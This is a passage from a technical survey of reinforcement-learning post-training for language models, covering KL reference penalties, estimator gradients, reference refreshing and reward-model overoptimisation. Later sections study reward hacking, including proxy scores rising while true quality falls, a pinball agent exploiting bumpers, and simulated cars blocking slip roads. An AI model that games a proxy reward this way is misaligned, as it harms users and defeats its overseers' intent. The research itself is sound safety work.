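Reducing the gap at its source avoids the trade-off between bias and variance. For numerical mismatch, the most thorough remedy is to make the sampler and the training software compute exactly the same probabilities, as VeXact does. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), by Qi and several of the same colleagues, recommends a simpler option, which is to replace the BF16 number format with FP16 in both programs. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 rounds eight times more finely, so it can represent 257 exactly while BF16 can't. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of values, so training has to scale its gradients up to keep the smallest ones from being rounded to zero.

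Qi and colleagues later noted that exact matching often requires particular software or model designs, which limits its use. Systems that sample in even lower precision to save time also have to accept some mismatch, so they still need a correction or a limit.

For mixture-of-experts models, replaying the sampler's choice of experts during training (routing replay) also reduces the gap. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, DPPO without routing replay did better than GRPO and CISPO with it, and adding routing replay improved DPPO further. Limiting policy change and replaying routing therefore seem to solve partly different problems.

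Zheng and colleagues at Qwen give the most detailed recipe, from experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They sampled in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit precision, which made the mismatch deliberately severe. Their advice depends on how many updates each batch supplies:

| Updates per batch | Most stable method |
|---|---|
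| 1 | Policy gradient with token-level importance weights |
| 2 | The same, with clipping and replay of the training software's routing |
| 4 or 8 | The same, with clipping and replay of the sampler's routing |

Removing the importance weights made training collapse quickly with one update per batch. Training with more than one update per batch needed both clipping and routing replay. The same algorithm, which Qi and colleagues call MiniRL, collapsed in their test. They did not use a mixture-of-experts model, so routing replay could not have helped, and the two results do not directly contradict each other.

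The learning rate is the remaining control. Song and colleagues recommend finding the stability boundary with a few trial runs, then choosing the interval and learning rate together. Under their law, if doubling the interval requires halving the learning rate, each update moves the policy about half as far, so the system must process updates considerably faster to gain anything. AsyncWebRL produced training data 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as the synchronous system it replaced, with a lag of at most two versions, though part of the speedup came from other engineering improvements.

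A falling learning rate could in principle keep the early speed and avoid collapse. In the Llama setup with an interval of 32, training at a constant rate of $10^{-7}$ collapses at update 320, when the accumulated learning rate reaches $3.2\times10^{-5}$. If the rate halved every 100 updates instead, the accumulated rate would never exceed $2\times10^{-5}$, and the product of interval and learning rate would enter the stable range after the first halving. Song and colleagues tested only constant rates, so whether such a schedule would work is an open question.

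## Total drift from the starting model and the reference penalty

A limit on each update does not limit the whole run. Suppose a run takes 1,000 updates, each with a KL divergence of 0.00001 nats per response. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the squared length of the parameter change, if the Fisher matrix from TRPO defines length. After $n$ updates of equal size $d$, the total divergence is therefore roughly

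$$D_{\text{total}} \approx n\,d\,\big[1+(n-1)\,c\big]$$

where $c$ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of updates. If the directions are random, $c$ is 0 and the total is 0.01 nats. If all the updates point the same way, $c$ is 1 and the total is 10 nats. Even an average cosine of 0.01 gives 0.11 nats, eleven times the random total. Real runs fall somewhere in between, because sampling noise tends to cancel while the reward keeps pushing in similar directions.

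The formula assumes that the Fisher matrix stays constant, which fails over long distances, so it can overestimate or underestimate the divergence from the starting policy. In the earlier example with two equally likely tokens, 100 updates each raised one logit by 0.05. The formula predicts 3.1 nats, but the true divergence is 0.65, because raising a logit barely changes the distribution once the token's probability is close to 1. If a token instead starts at a probability of 0.001 and 1,000 updates each raise its logit by 0.007, the formula predicts 0.02 nats, but the true divergence is 2.9, because each update shifts more probability as the token becomes more common.

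Summing the KL divergences of the separate updates does not bound the total drift either, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. The divergence between the first and last policies can exceed the sum, which is about 0.01 nats in the two-token example. Total variation (TV) does obey the triangle inequality, but the resulting bound is weak. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.00001 nats allows a TV of up to 0.0022. After about 450 such updates, the summed bound exceeds 1, the largest possible TV, and is no longer informative.

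### The penalty and its optimum

RLHF therefore usually charges the policy for its distance from a fixed reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one nat of drift, in units of reward. For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

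$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the same formula for rewards of 0 and 1, and notes that $Z$ is intractable because it sums over all possible responses. Training therefore has to approach the optimum by gradient steps.

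Suppose the reference policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and that A scores 0 and B scores 1. The optimum depends on the coefficient as follows:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Probability of B | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

If response B's reward is 1 higher than response A's, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of B against A by $e^{1/\beta}$. For any other reward gap, the factor is $e$ to the power of the gap divided by $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$, so coefficients from recipes with different reward scales are not comparable. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, and a response that the reference policy can never produce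 still has zero probability.

The objective also bounds total drift. The policy starts equal to the reference, so the penalty starts at zero. As long as the objective doesn't fall below its starting value, $\beta$ times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the average divergence is then at most 20 nats per response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a bound on drift for idealised, exact gradient ascent, and notes that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

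### In the reward or in the loss

Training software can apply the penalty in two places. Early RLHF systems put it in the reward, subtracting $\beta(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token and adding the reward model's score at the end of the response. The algorithm treats the penalty as a number, like any other reward. A token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens, so training discourages tokens that lead to text the reference policy would rarely generate.

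GRPO instead computes advantages from the task reward alone and subtracts a KL estimate from the objective as a separate term, which the software differentiates directly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes long training runs for reasoning models, gives the objective in this form.

A penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, so when PPO clips a token, the token loses the gradient from the penalty as well as from the task reward. A penalty added as a separate loss term keeps acting on clipped tokens. In GRPO, a penalty in the reward would also vary in strength from prompt to prompt, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

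Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, applied the reference penalty as a separate loss term when they trained a Norwegian chatbot with another language model as the judge. They calculated it with the estimator of Amini and colleagues, which covers the whole vocabulary at each position. This added negligible computation, since training passes the text through the model anyway. They also no longer needed a separate term to control entropy.

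### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

A separate loss term has a trap, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found in published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries. An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not generally have the right gradient. The divergence is an average over responses from the current policy, so a change in the parameters affects both the quantity being averaged and how often each response appears. For an estimate $k$,

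$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it produces only the first term. What that term amounts to depends on which of Schulman's three estimators the software uses, with samples from the current policy:

- For $k_1=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The loss adds noise and no penalty.
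- For $k_2=\tfrac12(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))^2$, the gradient is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to the correct gradient, although $k_2$ itself is biased.
- For $k_3$, the average is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

The two-response example shows how large the error is. The table gives the average slope of each loss with respect to B's logit, with B's reference probability fixed at 0.1.

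| Current probability of B | Correct slope | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.89 |

Near the reference policy, $k_3$ pulls the policy back with almost the right strength. When the probability of A is close to zero, the pull is 13 times too strong, so $k_3$ leads to a different optimum. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal probability of A is 0.04% under the intended penalty and 8.9% under the reversed one.

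Tang and Munos then tested the effect on language models by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems. With a coefficient of 0.001, $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave almost the same reward at each level of drift. Differentiating $k_1$ gave the least reward for a given amount of drift, whatever the coefficient. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and $k_3$ made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

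Even a correct gradient for each token is incomplete, because a token also affects which states the model visits next. The full gradient weights each token by the log ratios of that token and all later ones:

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_s\mid s_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_s\mid s_s)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

A penalty in the reward automatically includes the later terms if training does not discount them. A loss that handles each token separately leaves them out, as does Samuel and colleagues' full-vocabulary version. In the imitation experiment, including the later terms reduced the divergence faster.

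*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms these results for the three estimators and describes a loss that has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. It also notes that the $k_2$ gradient is exact only on responses from the current policy, and approximate once training has taken several steps on a batch. Readers therefore need more than the published coefficient to tell how strongly the penalty held a policy to the reference model. They also need to know the estimator, where the penalty was applied, and whether it was summed or averaged over tokens.

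### Adaptive coefficients and fixed budgets

The right coefficient is hard to know in advance, so early RLHF work adjusted it during the run. In the 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence from the reference policy and updated the coefficient with a simple controller:

$$\beta_{n+1}=\beta_n\left(1+0.1\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

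If the target is 10 nats and the policy is 15 nats from the reference model, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this error at 0.2 and raises the coefficient by 2%, so doubling the coefficient takes 35 such updates. PPO's own adaptive penalty doubles its coefficient in one step, but it penalises divergence from the previous policy, so it controls the size of each policy update, not total drift.

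The target is a budget for the whole run. A simpler way to enforce a budget is to stop training once the policy reaches it. For a given budget, the policy with the highest expected reward has the same form as $\pi^*$, with the coefficient chosen so that the drift equals the budget. In the two-response example, a budget of 0.41 nats corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5 and gives B a probability of 45%. Budgets normally apply to an average over prompts, so they allow large changes on a few. If the policy moves 10 nats on 1% of prompts and does not change on the rest, the average is 0.1 nats.

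An anchor can be something other than the previous policy or the first one. Le, George and colleagues (2022) argued in *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* that staying near the previous policy slows recovery when that policy is bad. They added a second anchor, a weighted average of up to 40 past policies, and trained a small network to choose the weights. Their method had the best average score on each of three simple control tasks. The same tests give little reason to prefer adaptive penalty coefficients in general. A fixed penalty towards the previous policy scored slightly higher than an adaptive one on two tasks, but did much worse on the third and varied widely between runs.

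### Tight clipping without a reference penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, directly test whether limits on single updates can replace the reference penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against reference summaries from the dataset.

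One group of runs had a reference penalty in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.05. The other had an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{model}}(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by the response length $|y|$ stops the model from getting a larger bonus simply by writing more. Without this correction, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This is the same form that a reference penalty gives, but without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so only the reward can favour fluent text over random tokens.

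Çağatan and Akgün tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and several learning rates. The reference-penalty runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and remained stable at all three sizes. The runs with an entropy bonus went as follows:

| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimisation |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, better than the starting model |
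| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Overoptimisation at every coefficient, no better than the starting model |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimisation |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

The bonus does not explain the stable runs, since training the 1-billion-parameter model at the lower learning rate worked about as well without it. The bonus fell during stable runs and rose during overoptimised ones.

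The researchers also measured the KL divergence between successive policies. In the runs with a reference penalty, the divergence stayed bounded, even when the penalty was so weak that the model eventually overoptimised. In the runs with an entropy bonus, it kept growing, even though some of those runs used learning rates 10 to 20 times lower.

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether tighter clipping would stop this by reducing the clip range for the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001. The drift still grew and the model still overoptimised. A likely reason is that clipping never affects the first of the 16 gradient steps taken on each batch. A narrower range may remove much of the gradient from the later steps, but the unclipped first steps still add up over many batches.

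Çağatan and Akgün trace the cause to the objective. When the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows when a sampled response becomes less likely, so it does not restrain the policy in this way. They also reversed the sign of the bonus. With a coefficient of 0.05, the 1-billion-parameter model then trained well at the higher learning rate, but no setting produced a stable improvement for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

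The clipping result is strong evidence that a very narrow clip range does not by itself guarantee a stable run. It does not show that clipping fails whenever the reference penalty is absent, because the entropy bonus also encouraged drift in these runs. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with only one random seed, on one task and with older, fairly small models. The middle-sized model was the least stable, which could partly be chance. At similar KL divergences from the starting model, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had overoptimised badly and the other two had not, so a KL divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

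### Refreshing the reference

A fixed reference model can eventually hold training back. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss in long runs and updates became smaller. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says training usually stalls after a few hundred steps. If the KL term is summed over tokens and multiplied by a coefficient of 0.001, an average drift of 0.05 nats per token gives a 10,000-token response a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

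*Scaling Up RL* addresses this with ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser state. The measured KL divergence then drops to zero, but the policy retains all its earlier drift, which the penalty no longer opposes. Keeping a copy of the original model makes it possible to measure the total drift.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives the exact effect for an ideal case. If training reaches the optimum before each refresh, the policy after $t$ rounds is

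$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the optimum for a single round with the coefficient divided by $t$. In the two-response example with a coefficient of 1, the probability of B is 23% after one round, 45% after two, 86% after four and 99.96% after ten, the same figures as in the table of coefficients. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its latest reference, but the total after ten rounds is 2.30 nats.

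The same paper argues that refreshing the reference is not equivalent to lowering the penalty coefficient from the start, because the path the policy takes during training also matters. In its example, there is one prompt, and the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. With a fixed reference, getting close to the maximum reward requires a weak penalty. Plain gradient ascent can then make a best response exponentially unlikely before its probability recovers, even while the average reward rises. The gradient almost vanishes in the meantime, so learning takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

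Strong penalties with regular refreshes avoid the problem because each round's target is nearby and easy to reach. For a simplified PPO without clipping, the paper proves that the number of steps grows only as the cube of the desired accuracy. The proof assumes that training adjusts weights on fixed features and that the reward is linear in those features. The paper also proves a result for a version with clipping. In that version, the penalty determines the target policy and clipping limits the sampling noise from large importance weights, so clipping complements the penalty rather than replacing it.

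According to the same paper, DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL explicitly refresh the reference policy. Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 do so implicitly, because their objective fits the log ratio between the new and latest policies to the reward, so the latest policy is always the reference.

The theory assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward is flawed, refreshes move the policy just as efficiently towards whatever it favours. In experiments with a learned reward, however, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that refreshing improved results on the summarisation task, and that the reward model was more accurate on the resulting policies (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They attribute this to flatter optima, where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward.

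### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models omit the reference penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the usual objective with the penalty but sets its coefficient to zero, following recent practice. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose developers omitted the penalty when training on rewards that a program checks.

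The main argument for dropping the reference penalty, as *Scaling Up RL* reports it, is that a model naturally moves far from its starting point when it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so the penalty opposes the change that training is meant to produce. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. The penalty also seems less necessary when a program checks the answers, because there is no reward model to become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Dropping it avoids running a second copy of the model on every response. According to the survey, methods without any such regularisation rely on clipping, prompt selection and reward normalisation for stability.

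The closed-form optimum suggests that a small penalty need not reduce accuracy much. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.001, the optimal policy is almost always right if the reference policy has a reasonable probability of being right. If the reference is right 10% of the time, a policy can be right every time at a divergence of only 2.3 nats by keeping the correct responses in their original proportions. Without a penalty, the objective scores this policy the same as one that always writes the same strange but correct answer, which might be 50 nats from the reference. This argument applies only to the optimum, and a penalty can still slow progress towards it.

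*Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty because it made training more stable and preserved entropy, and used refreshes to prevent the stall. A reward that a program can check does not guarantee that training improves the model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs on one or a few GPUs, all with rewards of this kind. In one case the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, though this does not show whether a reference penalty would have helped.

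Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting the KL penalty is risky when a reward model or another language model gives the score, but they do not conclude that training needs a reference policy. They instead penalise the size of the reward gradient, which steers training towards flatter optima and lets the policy move far from its starting point. This gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty across their experiments with learned rewards, model judges and rule-based mathematics rewards.

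## What a drift limit can and cannot do when the reward is flawed

TRPO's improvement bound holds for whatever reward function the algorithm optimises. In RLHF that function is the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want (the true reward). Every update can therefore raise the score while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a model answers a medical question with a careful response A 90% of the time and a confident but false response B 10% of the time. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, while people who checked the facts would score A at 1 and B at 0. Each update that raises the proxy reward by 0.01 then lowers the true reward by 0.01. Limiting the size of each update only makes this decline smoother, while the training curve shows the proxy reward rising steadily.

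### Why staying close should help

A reward model is most reliable near its training data, which usually come from an early version of the policy, so limiting total drift helps limit the reward model's error. Suppose its average error on the starting policy's responses is 0.05 and its largest possible error is 1. If a new policy has a total variation (TV) distance of 0.1 from the starting policy, measured over whole responses, the average error is at most 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.15. At a TV distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.55, which gives little assurance when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

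This argument bounds the damage but does not rule it out, because training favours responses with high scores, and some scores are high only because of errors in the reward. How quickly these errors outweigh real improvement has to be measured.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

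They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no reference penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold scores well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

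$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula for best-of-$n$ on data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the gold score up to 10 nats.

The formulas also imply that the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A KL budget can therefore be well away from the best value and still leave the model better than it started, but finding the peak requires a measure of true quality.

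Adding a reference penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update slows the growth of total drift, and that this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

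KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Later experiments by Çağatan and Akgün show that this does not hold for every set of models.

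The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a reward model. The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not the gap between labels and what people want, so they probably understate the problem.

### Later tests

The same curve appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

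Lambert describes a recurring pattern in practical RLHF in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The AlpacaEval results of the DPPO run with a learned reward worsened as training continued, which fits this pattern.

### When a few errors are enormous

Overoptimisation curves describe averages, and in these experiments a moderate KL budget improved the model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL limit can always ensure such an improvement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and show that the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur.

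A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of responses with reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Relative probabilities within the groups above and below $t$ stay the same. The rare high-reward responses contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, because each has a reward above $t$. Their contribution to the KL divergence is roughly their new probability times the log of the factor by which it grew, and this approaches zero as $t$ increases.

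Suppose, for example, that the starting policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that $c$ is 10:

| Threshold $t$ | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | $10^{-27}$ | 0.000001% | 15 | 0.0000004 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the starting policy in only one response in 100 million, so the true reward has hardly changed, yet the proxy reward has risen by 15. With an exponential tail, the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold. For light-tailed rewards in general, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

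Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are large only for responses of middling true quality, so selecting for very high scores yields middling responses.

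The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which would make them light-tailed. The scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

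So catastrophic Goodhart did not seem to be a practical danger for these models. The evidence is limited to two models and an incomplete search, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. To explain why overoptimisation still occurs if rewards are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues argue that errors are not independent of true quality, because the responses that most inflate a score also tend to be bad. If so, the KL penalty cannot fully explain RLHF's success.

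A bounded reward, such as 0 or 1 for a mathematics answer, rules out the heavy-tailed result, but it does not limit the harm a response can do. A response that earns a reward of 1 may also delete a user's files.

### How far a rare behaviour can rise

For harm of this kind, the relevant question is how common a rare behaviour can become within a given KL budget. Suppose the starting policy shows the behaviour in a fraction $p$ of responses and the new policy in a fraction $q$. The smallest possible KL divergence between the two policies is

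$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only the frequency of the behaviour and keeps all other proportions the same. With a budget of 1 nat per response, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to about 9.5%, because the first term, $0.095\log(95{,}000)$, is 1.09 and the second is −0.09. The table gives the maximum $q$ for other cases.

| KL budget per response | $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p$ = 1 in a million | $p$ = 1 in a billion |
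|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A behaviour's initial rarity gives little protection because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. With a 1-nat budget, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start lowers the ceiling on its final probability only from 9.5% to 5.9%. Over a 1,000-token response, 1 nat averages 0.001 nats per token, about as much as the numerical mismatch between sampling and training software in some systems.

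The ceiling is the most the budget permits, and training moves towards it only if the proxy reward favours the behaviour. Under the usual reference penalty, however, a modest reward advantage can be enough for this. With a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy shows the one-in-a-million behaviour 9.5% of the time if such responses score 0.58 higher than all others.

### Capping the ratio for whole responses

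A limit on the probability ratio of each whole response gives much stronger protection. Suppose that no response is more than $M$ times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy, and let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that response $y$ does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; M\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,h(y) = M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h]$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $M$ times what it is under the reference policy. This bound holds for every measure of harm, including ones nobody has thought to specify.

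Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent called a quantiliser around this property. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% gives an expected cost at most ten times the base distribution's, and sampling from the top 1% gives at most a hundred times. No other strategy with the same cost limit does better on the proxy.

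A quantiliser that samples from the top 37% has a ratio cap of 2.72 and a KL divergence of 1 nat. Under the cap, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 2.72 in a million. A KL limit of 1 nat without the cap would let it become 35,000 times as common as that.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property, because it can only select a response that appears among the $n$ samples. With $n$ = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, and a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to at most 0.1%. A KL limit of 5.9 nats alone would allow the same behaviour to rise to 48%, so policies with equal KL divergences can again carry very different risks.

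If rewards are bounded, the ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is also capped under the reference penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. The cap is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$, but about 485 million when $\beta = 0.05$.

Ratio caps protect only against behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If that policy gives padded answers 10% of the time, a cap of 10 allows the trained policy to give them every time. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation with best-of-$n$ sampling, which caps the ratio at $n$.

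Caps on probability ratios multiply over repeated decisions, just as token ratios multiply over a long response. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. If only overestimation is limited, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better worst case. If neither kind of error is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

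Carey then tried quantilisers on three simple games with flawed rewards, including a video pinball game in which an optimiser could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers beat the reward-maximising agents in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the game of hopping forwards. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The agents were neural networks that learned from a few hundred or thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilisers.

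### Penalising unfamiliar states more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a penalty that falls between a KL limit and a strict ratio cap. They based it on a formal definition of a reasonable proxy, which must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's.

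One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. When training maximised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads. This kept traffic on the motorway moving fast, but the drivers waiting to join it never reached their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With $G$ for the improvement in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde{G}$ for the improvement in the proxy, both in standard deviations under the base policy,

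$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{G}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The ratio compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 3 instead, the bound is slightly negative and guarantees no improvement.

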